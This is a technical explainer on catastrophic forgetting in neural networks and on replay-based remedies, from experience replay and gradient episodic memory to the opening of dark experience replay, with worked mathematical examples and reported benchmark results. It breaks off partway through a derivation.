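# Experience Replay and Dark Experience Replay in Continual Learning, and Their Limits for Language Models

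## Catastrophic forgetting and how it is measured

A neural network learns by adjusting numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of training examples. Continual learning means training a network on data whose distribution changes over time, without retraining it from scratch. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of performance on earlier data when the network trains on new data. Experience replay reduces forgetting by storing some old examples and mixing them with the new ones during training. Dark experience replay, a variant from 2020, also stores the network's earlier outputs for those examples and trains the network to reproduce them. Researchers developed both methods largely on small image classifiers. Large language models also forget, but it is less clear how well these methods work for them.

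When new data arrive after a long training run, training the network on them alone damages what it could already do, and even continued training on old and new data together often gives disappointing results. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, report that companies instead tend to retrain the whole network from scratch periodically on all the data, even though the computation is expensive.

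Catastrophic forgetting became widely known through a 1989 experiment by McCloskey and Cohen. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100 percent to 20 percent within one to five learning trials on the twos. Five trials later it was 1 percent, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the old sums right. The forgetting is called "catastrophic" because people who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

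Specialists had expected some interference, but not this much. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. They do not, and a very small example shows why.

### Why training on new data raises the old loss

Suppose a network with two weights computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Each task has one example. The old task's input is (1, 1), the new task's input is (1, 0), and the correct output for both is 1. Training minimizes the loss, which is half the squared error. Both tasks use $w_1$, but only the old task uses $w_2$.

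Gradient descent on the old task starts with both weights at zero and raises them equally until $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$, where the old loss is zero. The network then outputs 0.5 for the new input, which is too low, and only $w_1$ can correct it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step on the new task moves $w_1$ to 0.55, which raises the output for the old input to 1.05 and the old loss to 0.00125. Training on the new example doesn't lower $w_2$ to compensate, so the old error keeps growing. When $w_1$ reaches 1, the new task is solved, but the output for the old input is 1.5 and the old loss is 0.125.

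Yet the weights $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$ solve both tasks exactly, and gradient descent on the two examples together finds them, so the network had enough capacity for both tasks. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi point out that a deep network that forgets the first of two tasks when trained on them in sequence can likewise learn both if examples from the two tasks alternate.

For networks of any size, the effect of one small step follows from calculus. Write $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ for the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, give a general formula for the change in an old loss. For a plain gradient step on the new task it becomes

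$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, g_{\text{old}}^\top g_{\text{new}}.$$

A training step on the new task lowers the old task's loss if the two tasks' gradients point in broadly the same direction, making their inner product positive, and raises it if they point in opposing directions. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced a training method that applies this test before each step, checking the angle between the new gradient and the gradients of earlier tasks.

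There is a wrinkle. A network that has just finished the old task sits near a minimum of the old loss, where $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero, and the formula then predicts almost no change. The damage comes from the next term of the expansion. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, write it as

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \Delta\theta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H \Delta\theta \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 .$$

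Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\Delta\theta$ for their total movement during the new task. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, and its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. In the two-weight example, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 2 and the weights move by 0.5, so the bound is 0.25, twice the actual loss of 0.125.

Forgetting therefore depends on how far the weights move and on how sharply the old loss curves at their starting point. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. They compared ordinary training with settings that favour flat minima, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Forgetting was 19.4 when both tasks used ordinary training and 1.6 when both used the flat-minima settings. It was 4.8 when only the first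 task used those settings and 12.5 when only the second did.

The approximation holds only for small changes in the weights. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that the bound becomes uninformative when the changes are large, though its experiments still found that curvature and forgetting rise together across networks of different sizes.

A network can avoid forgetting entirely if its weights never change, but then it cannot learn anything new. French describes the underlying problem as designing a system that is sensitive to new input without being radically disrupted by it. Keeping old abilities is usually called stability, and being able to learn new ones is called plasticity. Some methods improve stability by penalising changes to important weights, but too strong a penalty reduces plasticity.

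### Outputs, losses and distillation

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each possible class. These scores, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}} .$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same values, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

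The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. It is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability: about 0.41 in the example if the first class is correct. To compare two whole distributions $p$ and $q$, researchers use the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero only when the two are identical.

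Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. A common loss is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}})$, often computed after dividing all logits by a constant called the temperature, which flattens the probabilities when it exceeds 1. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the correct label alone. For a handwritten 2, a teacher might assign 5 percent probability to 3 and almost none to 6, so the student also learns that this 2 looks a little like a 3. In continual learning, the teacher is normally an earlier version of the student.

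### Three settings and two reference points

How badly a network forgets depends heavily on what it has to do at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. All three can be illustrated with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, split into five tasks: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. The network trains on one pair at a time.

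In task-incremental learning, the network is given the pair each image comes from and only has to choose between two digits. In domain-incremental learning, the network isn't given the pair, but the task is the same for every pair, which is to classify the digit as even or odd. In class-incremental learning, the network must identify which of the ten digits the image shows. This setting is the hardest because the network must distinguish digits, such as 2 and 9, that never appeared in the same stretch of training.

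Results need a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is training on each task in turn without countering forgetting, and the upper one is joint training on the data of all tasks at once. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, measured both on the five pairs of digits, using the same small network and averaging over 20 runs.

| Setting | Question at test time | No countermeasure (%) | Joint training (%) |
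|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which of these two digits? | 87.2 | 99.7 |
| Domain-incremental | Even or odd? | 59.2 | 98.4 |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits? | 19.9 | 97.9 |

The class-incremental figure of 19.9 percent is almost what a network would score if it classified the last pair perfectly and got every other digit wrong. The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020), which introduced dark experience replay, reports 19.6 percent with no countermeasure and 92.2 percent with joint training. An accuracy of 87 percent would be a strong result in that setting, but a network reaches it on the digit pairs in task-incremental learning with no countermeasure.

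### Accuracy, forgetting and backward transfer

To measure forgetting, experimenters test the network on every task so far each time it finishes a new one. Suppose three tasks give these accuracies, in percent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 95 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 70 | 94 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 50 | 75 | 93 |

Write $a_{k,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $k$, and $T$ for the number of tasks. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

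$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j} = \frac{50 + 75 + 93}{3} \approx 72.7 .$$

Forgetting, as Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define it, is the drop from the best earlier accuracy on each old task to its final accuracy, averaged over the old tasks:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{k<T} a_{k,j} - a_{T,j}\Big) = \frac{(95-50)+(94-75)}{2} = 32 .$$

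Backward transfer, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, compares the final accuracy with the accuracy right after the network learned the task:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\big) = \frac{(50-95)+(75-94)}{2} = -32 .$$

Forgetting and backward transfer are equal in size and opposite in sign here only because accuracy on each task peaked right after the network trained on it. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first task is 70 after training on it, then 80, 60 and 50 after each of three more tasks. Forgetting for that task is 30 and backward transfer is −20, because training on the second task raised accuracy on the first.

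Average accuracy does not distinguish a lack of stability from a lack of plasticity. A network that forgets the first of two tasks and scores 0 on it and 100 on the second has the same average as one that scores 100 on the first and 0 on the second because it never learned it. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure what they call intransigence, the gap in accuracy on the newest task between a jointly trained network and the sequentially trained one. If joint training reached 96 on task 3 in the table, intransigence there would be 3 points, compared with 32 points of forgetting.

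All these measures count an ability as lost when the network stops giving the right answer, even though the ability may not be fully erased. French recounts that when Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained networks that seemed to have forgotten everything, the networks often recovered the old associations very quickly. Later work found that the loss was more complete in some cases.

### What counts as the old task for a language model

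A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it produces one logit for every entry in the vocabulary, so predicting the next token is a classification problem with a very large number of classes. The next-token loss for a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is the average cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) .$$

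Pretraining minimises this loss on a very large, varied body of text. Continued pretraining does the same on more plain text, such as text in a new language or from a specialist field. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a task or behaviour, typically instructions paired with good responses. Developers often follow fine-tuning with alignment, which uses human preferences to steer the model's behaviour.

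LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. It keeps each chosen weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns an addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. The model can still forget even though $W$ is fixed, because its outputs depend on the sum. *PLATE* (2026), a method for small trainable additions, uses the same quadratic approximation as Mirzadeh and colleagues and is designed to keep the additions out of directions in which the old loss curves steeply.

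For a digit classifier, the old task is a labelled dataset with a matching test set, but for a language model it is less clearly defined. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes how what the model should retain depends on the stage of training: general language ability during continued pretraining, existing capabilities during fine-tuning, and safety constraints and earlier preferences during alignment. Safety behaviour can also be the old task. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) examines models fine-tuned on safety and then on a capability, and suggests that this order may cause more forgetting than the reverse. According to *CapTrack* (2026), research on forgetting in language models has concentrated on factual knowledge and left the models' behaviour in conversation largely unexamined.

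An average score can hide the loss of factual knowledge, because a model that learns about one American president and forgets another can keep the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. It also subtracts the changes that guessing would produce, which can be many. On two-option questions, a model that guessed randomly both times would appear to forget 25 percent of the answers.

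Across almost 30 combinations of model and training stage, they found low to moderate forgetting overall, with larger losses in some categories, such as culture. Some of this forgetting was probably a failure to retrieve knowledge the models still had. For example, models specialised for programming sometimes answered a plain factual question with code. The losses were far smaller than the near-total losses on digit pairs. However, the models came from widely used training pipelines whose developers may already have mixed general text into the new data, so the results do not show how much a language model would forget without any protection.

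## Experience replay: storing and rehearsing past examples

Mixing old data with new is one of the oldest defences against catastrophic forgetting. Researchers in the 1990s called it rehearsal. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) cites papers by Lin and Murre from 1992 and by Robins from 1995 as early sources. Robins also tried rehearsal without stored data. He fed the network random inputs, recorded its outputs, and trained it on those pairs alongside the new examples.

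In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, replaying stored experience became common because it lets the agent learn more from each interaction with its environment. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, noted that the field had largely ignored replay as a remedy for forgetting. Their method, CLEAR, trains an agent on a mixture of new and stored experience. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers on a similar mixture, with buffers as small as one example per class, and this simple method beat more elaborate ones.

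### The algorithm

Each training step of experience replay (ER) has five parts:

1. Draw a batch of new examples, $B_{\text{new}}$.
2. Draw a batch of stored examples, $B_{\text{buf}}$, at random from the buffer.
3. Compute the average loss on each batch and add the two.
4. Update the weights with one gradient step on the sum.
5. Update the buffer: decide which new examples to store and which old ones to overwrite.

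The loss in the third part is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|B_{\text{new}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_{\text{new}}} \ell(f_\theta(x),y) + \frac{1}{|B_{\text{buf}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_{\text{buf}}} \ell(f_\theta(x),y),$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$ and $\ell$ is the usual loss, such as cross-entropy. Chaudhry and colleagues used ten new and ten stored examples per step, whatever the size of the buffer. They averaged the two gradients instead of adding them, which only halves the step.

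In the earlier two-weight network, the old input is (1, 1), the new input is (1, 0), and both weights are 0.5 after the old task. The first step with replay raises $w_1$ to 0.55, the same as without replay, because the old example has no error yet. The old output is now 1.05. On the second step, the stored example contributes a gradient of (0.05, 0.05) and the new one contributes (−0.45, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, their sum moves $w_1$ up to 0.59 and $w_2$ down to 0.495. Further steps move the weights towards (1, 0), which solves both tasks.

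A real buffer holds only a sample of the old data, and the network trains on that sample repeatedly. With 200 stored examples and ten draws per step, each example is drawn about 500 times in 10,000 steps. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato thought it obvious that a network trained directly on the buffer would overfit to it.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested this worry on handwritten digits, where the second task showed the same digits at a different rotation. Their buffer held ten examples from the first task, one per digit. The network's accuracy on the first task was 85 percent just after learning it, but fell to 40 percent after further training on the ten stored examples alone. When they trained on those examples together with the second task's data, the network still memorised all ten, but its accuracy on the first task was higher than after training on the second task's data alone, at every rotation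 they tried. They concluded that the new data act as a regulariser, preventing the network from fitting the stored examples in ways that fail on other old ones. The benefit depends on how related the tasks are. At rotations where an upside-down 2 can look like a 5, training on both sets gave only 30 percent accuracy on the first task, worse than training on the ten examples alone.

### Choosing what to store

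*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that rehearsal protects earlier learning only as well as the stored experience represents it. The simplest aim is to store a uniform random sample of everything seen so far. This is easy if the length of the data stream is known in advance. In continual learning the length is usually unknown, but reservoir sampling can maintain a uniform sample without it.

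Suppose the buffer has $M$ slots. The first $M$ examples fill it. When example $n$ arrives, with $n > M$, the rule picks a whole number from 1 to $n$ at random. If the number is $M$ or less, the new example overwrites the slot with that number. Otherwise the rule discards the new example.

After $n$ arrivals, every example so far is in the buffer with probability $M/n$. For the newest example this is immediate, since $M$ of the $n$ possible numbers lead to storage. For an older one, suppose the claim held one arrival earlier, so that the example was in the buffer with probability $M/(n-1)$. It loses its place only if the random number matches its slot, which has probability $1/n$. The new probability is therefore

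$$\frac{M}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{M}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{M}{n}.$$

The claim holds when the buffer first fills, at $n = M$, so it holds at every later arrival.

With 200 slots, example 1,000 enters the buffer with probability 200/1,000 = 0.2. Its chance of surviving the next thousand arrivals is

$$\frac{1000}{1001}\cdot\frac{1001}{1002}\cdots\frac{1999}{2000} = \frac{1}{2},$$

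so it is still there at example 2,000 with probability 0.1. The first example enters for certain but has to survive every arrival from 201 onwards, which it does with probability 200/2,000, also 0.1. Example 2,000 itself enters with probability 0.1.

Rolnick and colleagues implemented the same idea another way, by giving each stretch of experience a random number between 0 and 1 and keeping the stretches with the highest numbers. Neither version requires information about where one task ends and the next begins.

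A uniform sample of examples can still miss whole classes. If 85 equally common classes share 85 slots, a given class has no stored example about 37 percent of the time. Class-balanced rules avoid this by reserving slots for each class. Chaudhry and colleagues tested a ring buffer, which keeps the last few examples of each class, and two rules that choose examples by their features, the activations just before the final layer. One keeps examples near the class average, and the other keeps those near several cluster centres within the class.

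On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the three balanced rules scored within half a point of each other when the buffer held one example per class. Reservoir sampling was about 3.5 points behind the best of them. With 13 examples per class, reservoir sampling came out ahead, with 68.5 percent against 65.2 for the cluster rule. A ring buffer also leaves slots empty early on because it reserves them for later classes. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid that uses reservoir sampling until some class has only one example left and then switches to balanced storage.

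Herding picks examples whose average resembles the average of their class. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, used it to build a buffer for class-incremental learning. With room for $K$ images and $t$ classes so far, each class gets $K/t$ of them. If $\mu$ is the class's average feature vector and $\varphi(x)$ the feature vector of image $x$, the $k$-th choice is

$$p_k = \arg\min_x \left\lVert \mu - \frac{1}{k}\Big(\varphi(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\varphi(p_j)\Big)\right\rVert .$$

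Suppose four images of a class have features 0, 2, 5 and 5, with mean 3. Herding picks the 2 first because it is closest to 3. It then picks a 5 because 2 and 5 average 3.5, whereas 2 and 0 average 1. When new classes arrive and each class's share of the memory shrinks, iCaRL removes the images picked last, so the remaining ones still approximate the original class mean.

Published results conflict on whether herding beats random selection. *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) removed herding from iCaRL, kept everything else the same, and found no significant difference on CIFAR-100. *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* (2020) found that herding helped most methods, by varying amounts, and that iCaRL lost accuracy without it. This loss is plausible because iCaRL classifies a new image by comparing it with the average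 features of stored images, so a poor selection directly harms the classifier.

Gradient-based sample selection (GSS), from Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, looks for diversity instead. By the inner-product test for forgetting, each stored example marks half of all possible gradient directions as harmful. Two examples with nearly the same gradient mark nearly the same half, so the second adds little. GSS tries to fill the buffer $\mathcal{M}$ with examples whose gradients point in different directions, by minimising the sum of their cosine similarities:

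$$\min_{\mathcal{M}} \sum_{i,j\in\mathcal{M}} \frac{g_i^\top g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}.$$

Solving this exactly takes a lot of computation, so they also give a greedy rule. Each example's score is its highest cosine similarity to a few random buffer entries, plus 1 to keep it positive. Once the buffer is full, the rule considers a new example only if its score $c$ is below 1. It then picks a stored example, favouring high scores, and replaces it with probability $C_i/(C_i + c)$, where $C_i$ is the stored example's score. If the stored example picked scores 1.9, a new one scoring 0.8 would replace it about 70 percent of the time.

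The greedy rule reached 82.6 percent on the five pairs of digits with 300 slots, while random storage reached 37.5 percent. That gap overstates the rule's advantage over reservoir sampling, because the random baseline kept mostly examples from recent tasks. *Improving Replay Sample Selection and Storage for Less Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2023) adds that GSS doesn't balance the classes and can overwrite an informative example, because it still chooses what to replace partly at random.

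### Choosing what to replay, and how much

Most versions of ER draw stored examples uniformly. Some of those draws are wasted, because the next step on new data may leave an old example's loss unchanged or even lower it. Maximally interfered retrieval (MIR), from Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, looks for the examples that the step would damage most. It first computes the weights that a step on the new batch alone would produce:

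$$\theta^v = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L(B_{\text{new}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. It then draws a random set of candidates from the buffer and scores each by the increase in its loss,

$$s(x) = \ell(f_{\theta^v}(x),y) - \ell(f_\theta(x),y).$$

Finally, it restores the original weights $\theta$ and trains on the new batch together with the highest-scoring candidates. An example whose loss would rise from 0.2 to 0.9 takes priority over one whose loss would fall from 1.5 to 1.4, even though the network currently does worse on the second. In the digit experiments, the method scored 50 candidates and replayed ten. Limiting the candidates reduces computation and keeps the replayed examples varied, but the method still needs an extra gradient computation, plus two loss evaluations per candidate.

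MIR consistently outperformed uniform random draws in its original tests, which used small networks. Elaborate retrieval has helped less elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Study* reports that the developers of another method, REMIND, tried choosing examples by how often and how recently the network had replayed them, and got nearly the same results as with random draws.

*Watch Your Step* (Hickok and Kudithipudi, 2024) compared several other rules on a large pretrained object detector, fine-tuned on 15 datasets in turn with one replayed image for every new one. Two of the simplest rules beat all the others, including a combination of the two. The paper also tested reducing replay when the loss on new images fell below a threshold, on the theory that such images would cause little forgetting. Performance dropped significantly even when only 3 percent of new images fell below the threshold.

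The balance between old and new data also matters. Rolnick and colleagues varied it while an agent cycled through three tasks in a simulated environment. The table gives the average reward over all of training, so forgetting at any point lowers the score.

| Training data | Exploring | Collecting objects | Finding keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| New experience only | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| 75% new, 25% replayed | 30.28 | 7.83 | 17.86 |
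| 50% new, 50% replayed | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| Replayed experience only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |
| All three tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |

When replayed data makes up a quarter of the training data, it recovers most of the lost performance, and raising the share to half changes the score little. Training on replay alone does badly on the third task. It also slows learning on later tasks, because a new task makes up a small part of a buffer already full of old experience. When Rolnick and colleagues introduced a fourth task at different points, training on an equal mixture of new and replayed data worked about as well each time, while training on replay alone did worse the later the task was introduced.

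The replay rows score higher partly because CLEAR also trains the agent to match outputs stored with the old experience, much as dark experience replay does. Without this matching, the equal mixture scored 28.66, 7.79 and 16.63, still far above training without replay.

Buffer size mattered less than the mixture. In a run of 900 million frames, an agent with a buffer of 5 million frames, filled by reservoir sampling, forgot only slightly more than one with a buffer of 450 million. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from overfitting, because the agent trains on each frame in the smaller buffer more often.

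### Using the buffer as a constraint

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato kept a buffer but did not train on it. Their method, gradient episodic memory (GEM), uses the stored examples to check each step. While training on task $t$ with gradient $g$, it computes the gradient $g_k$ of the loss on the stored examples of every earlier task $k$ and requires

$$g^\top g_k \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } k < t .$$

If the condition holds, a small step is unlikely to raise the loss on any old task, provided the stored examples represent those tasks well. If it fails, GEM replaces $g$ with the closest vector $\tilde g$ that satisfies it:

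$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g - \tilde g\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde g^\top g_k \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } k<t .$$

This is a quadratic program with one variable per weight, which means more than a million variables for the CIFAR-100 network. GEM solves an equivalent problem with one variable per earlier task. "Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning" considers distillation, but argues that holding old predictions fixed would prevent new learning from improving old tasks. GEM's condition only stops the losses on old tasks from rising, so they can still fall.

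GEM computes gradients over the whole buffer at every step, which takes more and more computation as tasks accumulate. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaces GEM's many conditions with one. Averaged GEM (A-GEM) draws a random batch from the buffer, computes its gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$, and requires only that $\tilde g^\top g_{\text{ref}} \ge 0$.

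The solution then has a simple formula. If $g^\top g_{\text{ref}} \ge 0$, no change is necessary. Otherwise the closest permitted vector lies on the boundary, where $\tilde g^\top g_{\text{ref}} = 0$, and the shortest way there from $g$ runs along $g_{\text{ref}}$. So $\tilde g = g + \lambda g_{\text{ref}}$ for some number $\lambda$. Taking the inner product of both sides with $g_{\text{ref}}$ gives

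$$0 = g^\top g_{\text{ref}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\, g_{\text{ref}} .$$

Let $g = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (-1, 1)$. Their inner product is −1, so the condition fails. The squared length of $g_{\text{ref}}$ is 2, and the projection is

$$\tilde g = (1,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1,1) = (0.5,\ 0.5).$$

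Its inner product with $g_{\text{ref}}$ is zero and with $g$ is 0.5, so a small step lowers the new loss and leaves the buffer loss roughly unchanged. ER would average the two gradients to get (0, 0.5), and a small step would here lower the buffer loss and leave the new loss roughly unchanged.

A-GEM's single condition weakens the guarantee. Suppose two old tasks have gradients (−1, 0) and (3, 0), and the new gradient is (1, 0). The old gradients average (1, 0), so A-GEM takes the step if its batch reflects that average, which increases the loss on the first old task. GEM makes no update, even though the step would lower the average old loss. GEM therefore protects the worst-affected task better than A-GEM does, but is worse at improving the average.

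Both methods prevent further damage but don't repair damage already done. In the two-weight network, the old task's gradient is exactly zero at the start of the new task, so the first step passes the test and raises the old output to 1.05, where the projection then keeps it. The weights end near (1, 0.05), with an old loss of 0.00125, a hundredth of the loss without protection. Replay removes the rest. In the tiny-buffer experiments, Chaudhry and colleagues likewise found that A-GEM did not fully fit its stored examples, whereas ER did. ER was also faster, taking 116 seconds on a sequence of CIFAR-100 tasks, compared with 230 for A-GEM and 87 for training without protection.

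### Aligning gradients with Meta-Experience Replay

GEM and A-GEM correct gradients after they conflict. Meta-Experience Replay (MER), from Riemer and colleagues, tries to find weights at which they conflict less often, so that future learning also does less damage. For two examples $i$ and $j$, the ideal objective is

$$L_i + L_j - \alpha\, g_i^\top g_j ,$$

where $\alpha$ here sets how strongly to reward gradients that point the same way. Minimising this directly requires second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. MER gets a similar effect from Reptile, a procedure that Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, designed to find starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly.

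Reptile begins at weights $\phi$, takes several ordinary gradient steps on successive batches to reach $\tilde\phi$, and then moves only part of the way:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \epsilon(\tilde\phi - \phi).$$

Two batches are enough to see why this aligns gradients. Let $\bar g_1$ and $\bar g_2$ be their gradients at $\phi$, $H_1$ and $H_2$ their matrices of second derivatives there, and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The first step moves the weights by $-\alpha \bar g_1$, so the second gradient is no longer $\bar g_2$ but approximately $\bar g_2 - \alpha H_2 \bar g_1$. If either batch is equally likely to come first, the extra term averages

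$$-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(H_2\bar g_1 + H_1\bar g_2\right) = -\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\nabla\!\left(\bar g_1^\top \bar g_2\right).$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term pushes the weights towards a larger inner product. The effect disappears if both batches go into a single step, because neither gradient is then computed after the other's update. It grows with the learning rate and the number of successive steps, but the approximation is valid only while the product of those two quantities is small.

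MER combines Reptile with a reservoir buffer. For each new example, it forms several batches of that example and a few random ones from the buffer. It trains on one example at a time, which maximises the number of successive steps and so strengthens the alignment. After each batch, it moves the weights part of the way from their values before the batch to their values after it. After the last batch, it makes a similar partial move from the weights it had before the first batch, then updates the buffer. Repeating the new example in every batch ensures that the network learns it even if the reservoir rule doesn't store it.

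The many small steps make MER slow. Chaudhry and colleagues found that it took 755 seconds on the CIFAR-100 tasks, more than six times as long as ER. Researchers have still since adapted it to the continued pretraining of language models.

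## Dark experience replay: matching past outputs

Experience replay trains the network on only the correct label of each stored example, without using the richer information in the network's outputs. Several other methods protect old abilities by training the network to reproduce outputs it gave earlier. They differ in which inputs they use and when they record the outputs.

### Predecessors

Robins's rehearsal already matched recorded outputs on random inputs. In *Learning without Forgetting* (2016), Li and Hoiem used the new task's images instead. Before training on the new task, their method runs the old network on every new image and records its outputs for the old classes. Training then minimises the usual loss on the new labels plus a distillation loss that keeps the old-class outputs close to the recorded ones. This requires no old data. Li and Hoiem got nearly the same results with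 other losses for comparing the outputs. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) follows their recommended settings, a temperature of 2 and equal weights for the two losses, and handles longer sequences by adding one distillation loss per earlier task.

The choice of inputs matters more. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) points out that the new images may represent the old tasks poorly, so the method helps mainly when the new and old images are similar. If a network trained on digits is then trained on photographs of animals, matching the recorded outputs keeps its digit scores steady on cats and dogs, but its scores on actual digits can still drift. In class-incremental tests on CIFAR-10, Buzzega and colleagues found that Learning without Forgetting did no better than training with no protection against forgetting.

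iCaRL, the method that chooses its stored images by herding, distils on those images too. Its teacher is a copy of the network from the end of the previous task. Function distance regularisation (FDR), from Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, also uses stored images but records their outputs once, at the end of the task they belong to. Both methods have to know when a task ends, which is a problem if the data change gradually.

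Dark experience replay (DER) removes that requirement by recording the network's output for each example when the example enters the buffer. The name refers to "dark knowledge", a term from Hinton and co-authors for the information in a network's outputs beyond its top answer.

| Method | Inputs for matching | Network that supplies the target outputs | Needs task boundaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | New images | The network just before the new task | Yes |
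| iCaRL | Stored images as well as new ones | The network at the end of the previous task | Yes |
| FDR | Stored images | The network at the end of each image's own task | Yes |
| DER | Stored images | The network at the step when each image arrived | No |

An unrelated method, dynamically expandable representation, from *DER* (2021), has the same abbreviation.

### From KL divergence to logit matching

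Buzzega and colleagues start from an ideal objective. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the network's logits and $f_\theta(x)$ the probabilities after the softmax. Let $\theta_t^*$ be the weights at the end of task $t$, and $D_t$ the data of that task. While learning task $c$, the network should minimise

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \alpha\sum_{t<c} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_t}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_{\theta_t^*}(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x))\big],$$

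where $\alpha$ sets the weight of old behaviour against new learning. This requires all the old data and a copy of the network from every earlier task. A buffer $\mathcal{M}$ that stores each example $x$ with its logits $z$ replaces both. The sum over tasks then becomes an average over the buffer, with $\mathrm{softmax}(z)$ as the target.

Their last change is to replace the KL divergence with the squared distance between logits. Hinton and co-authors had shown that the two nearly coincide at a high temperature $\tau$. With $K$ classes, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the current logit $h_i$ is

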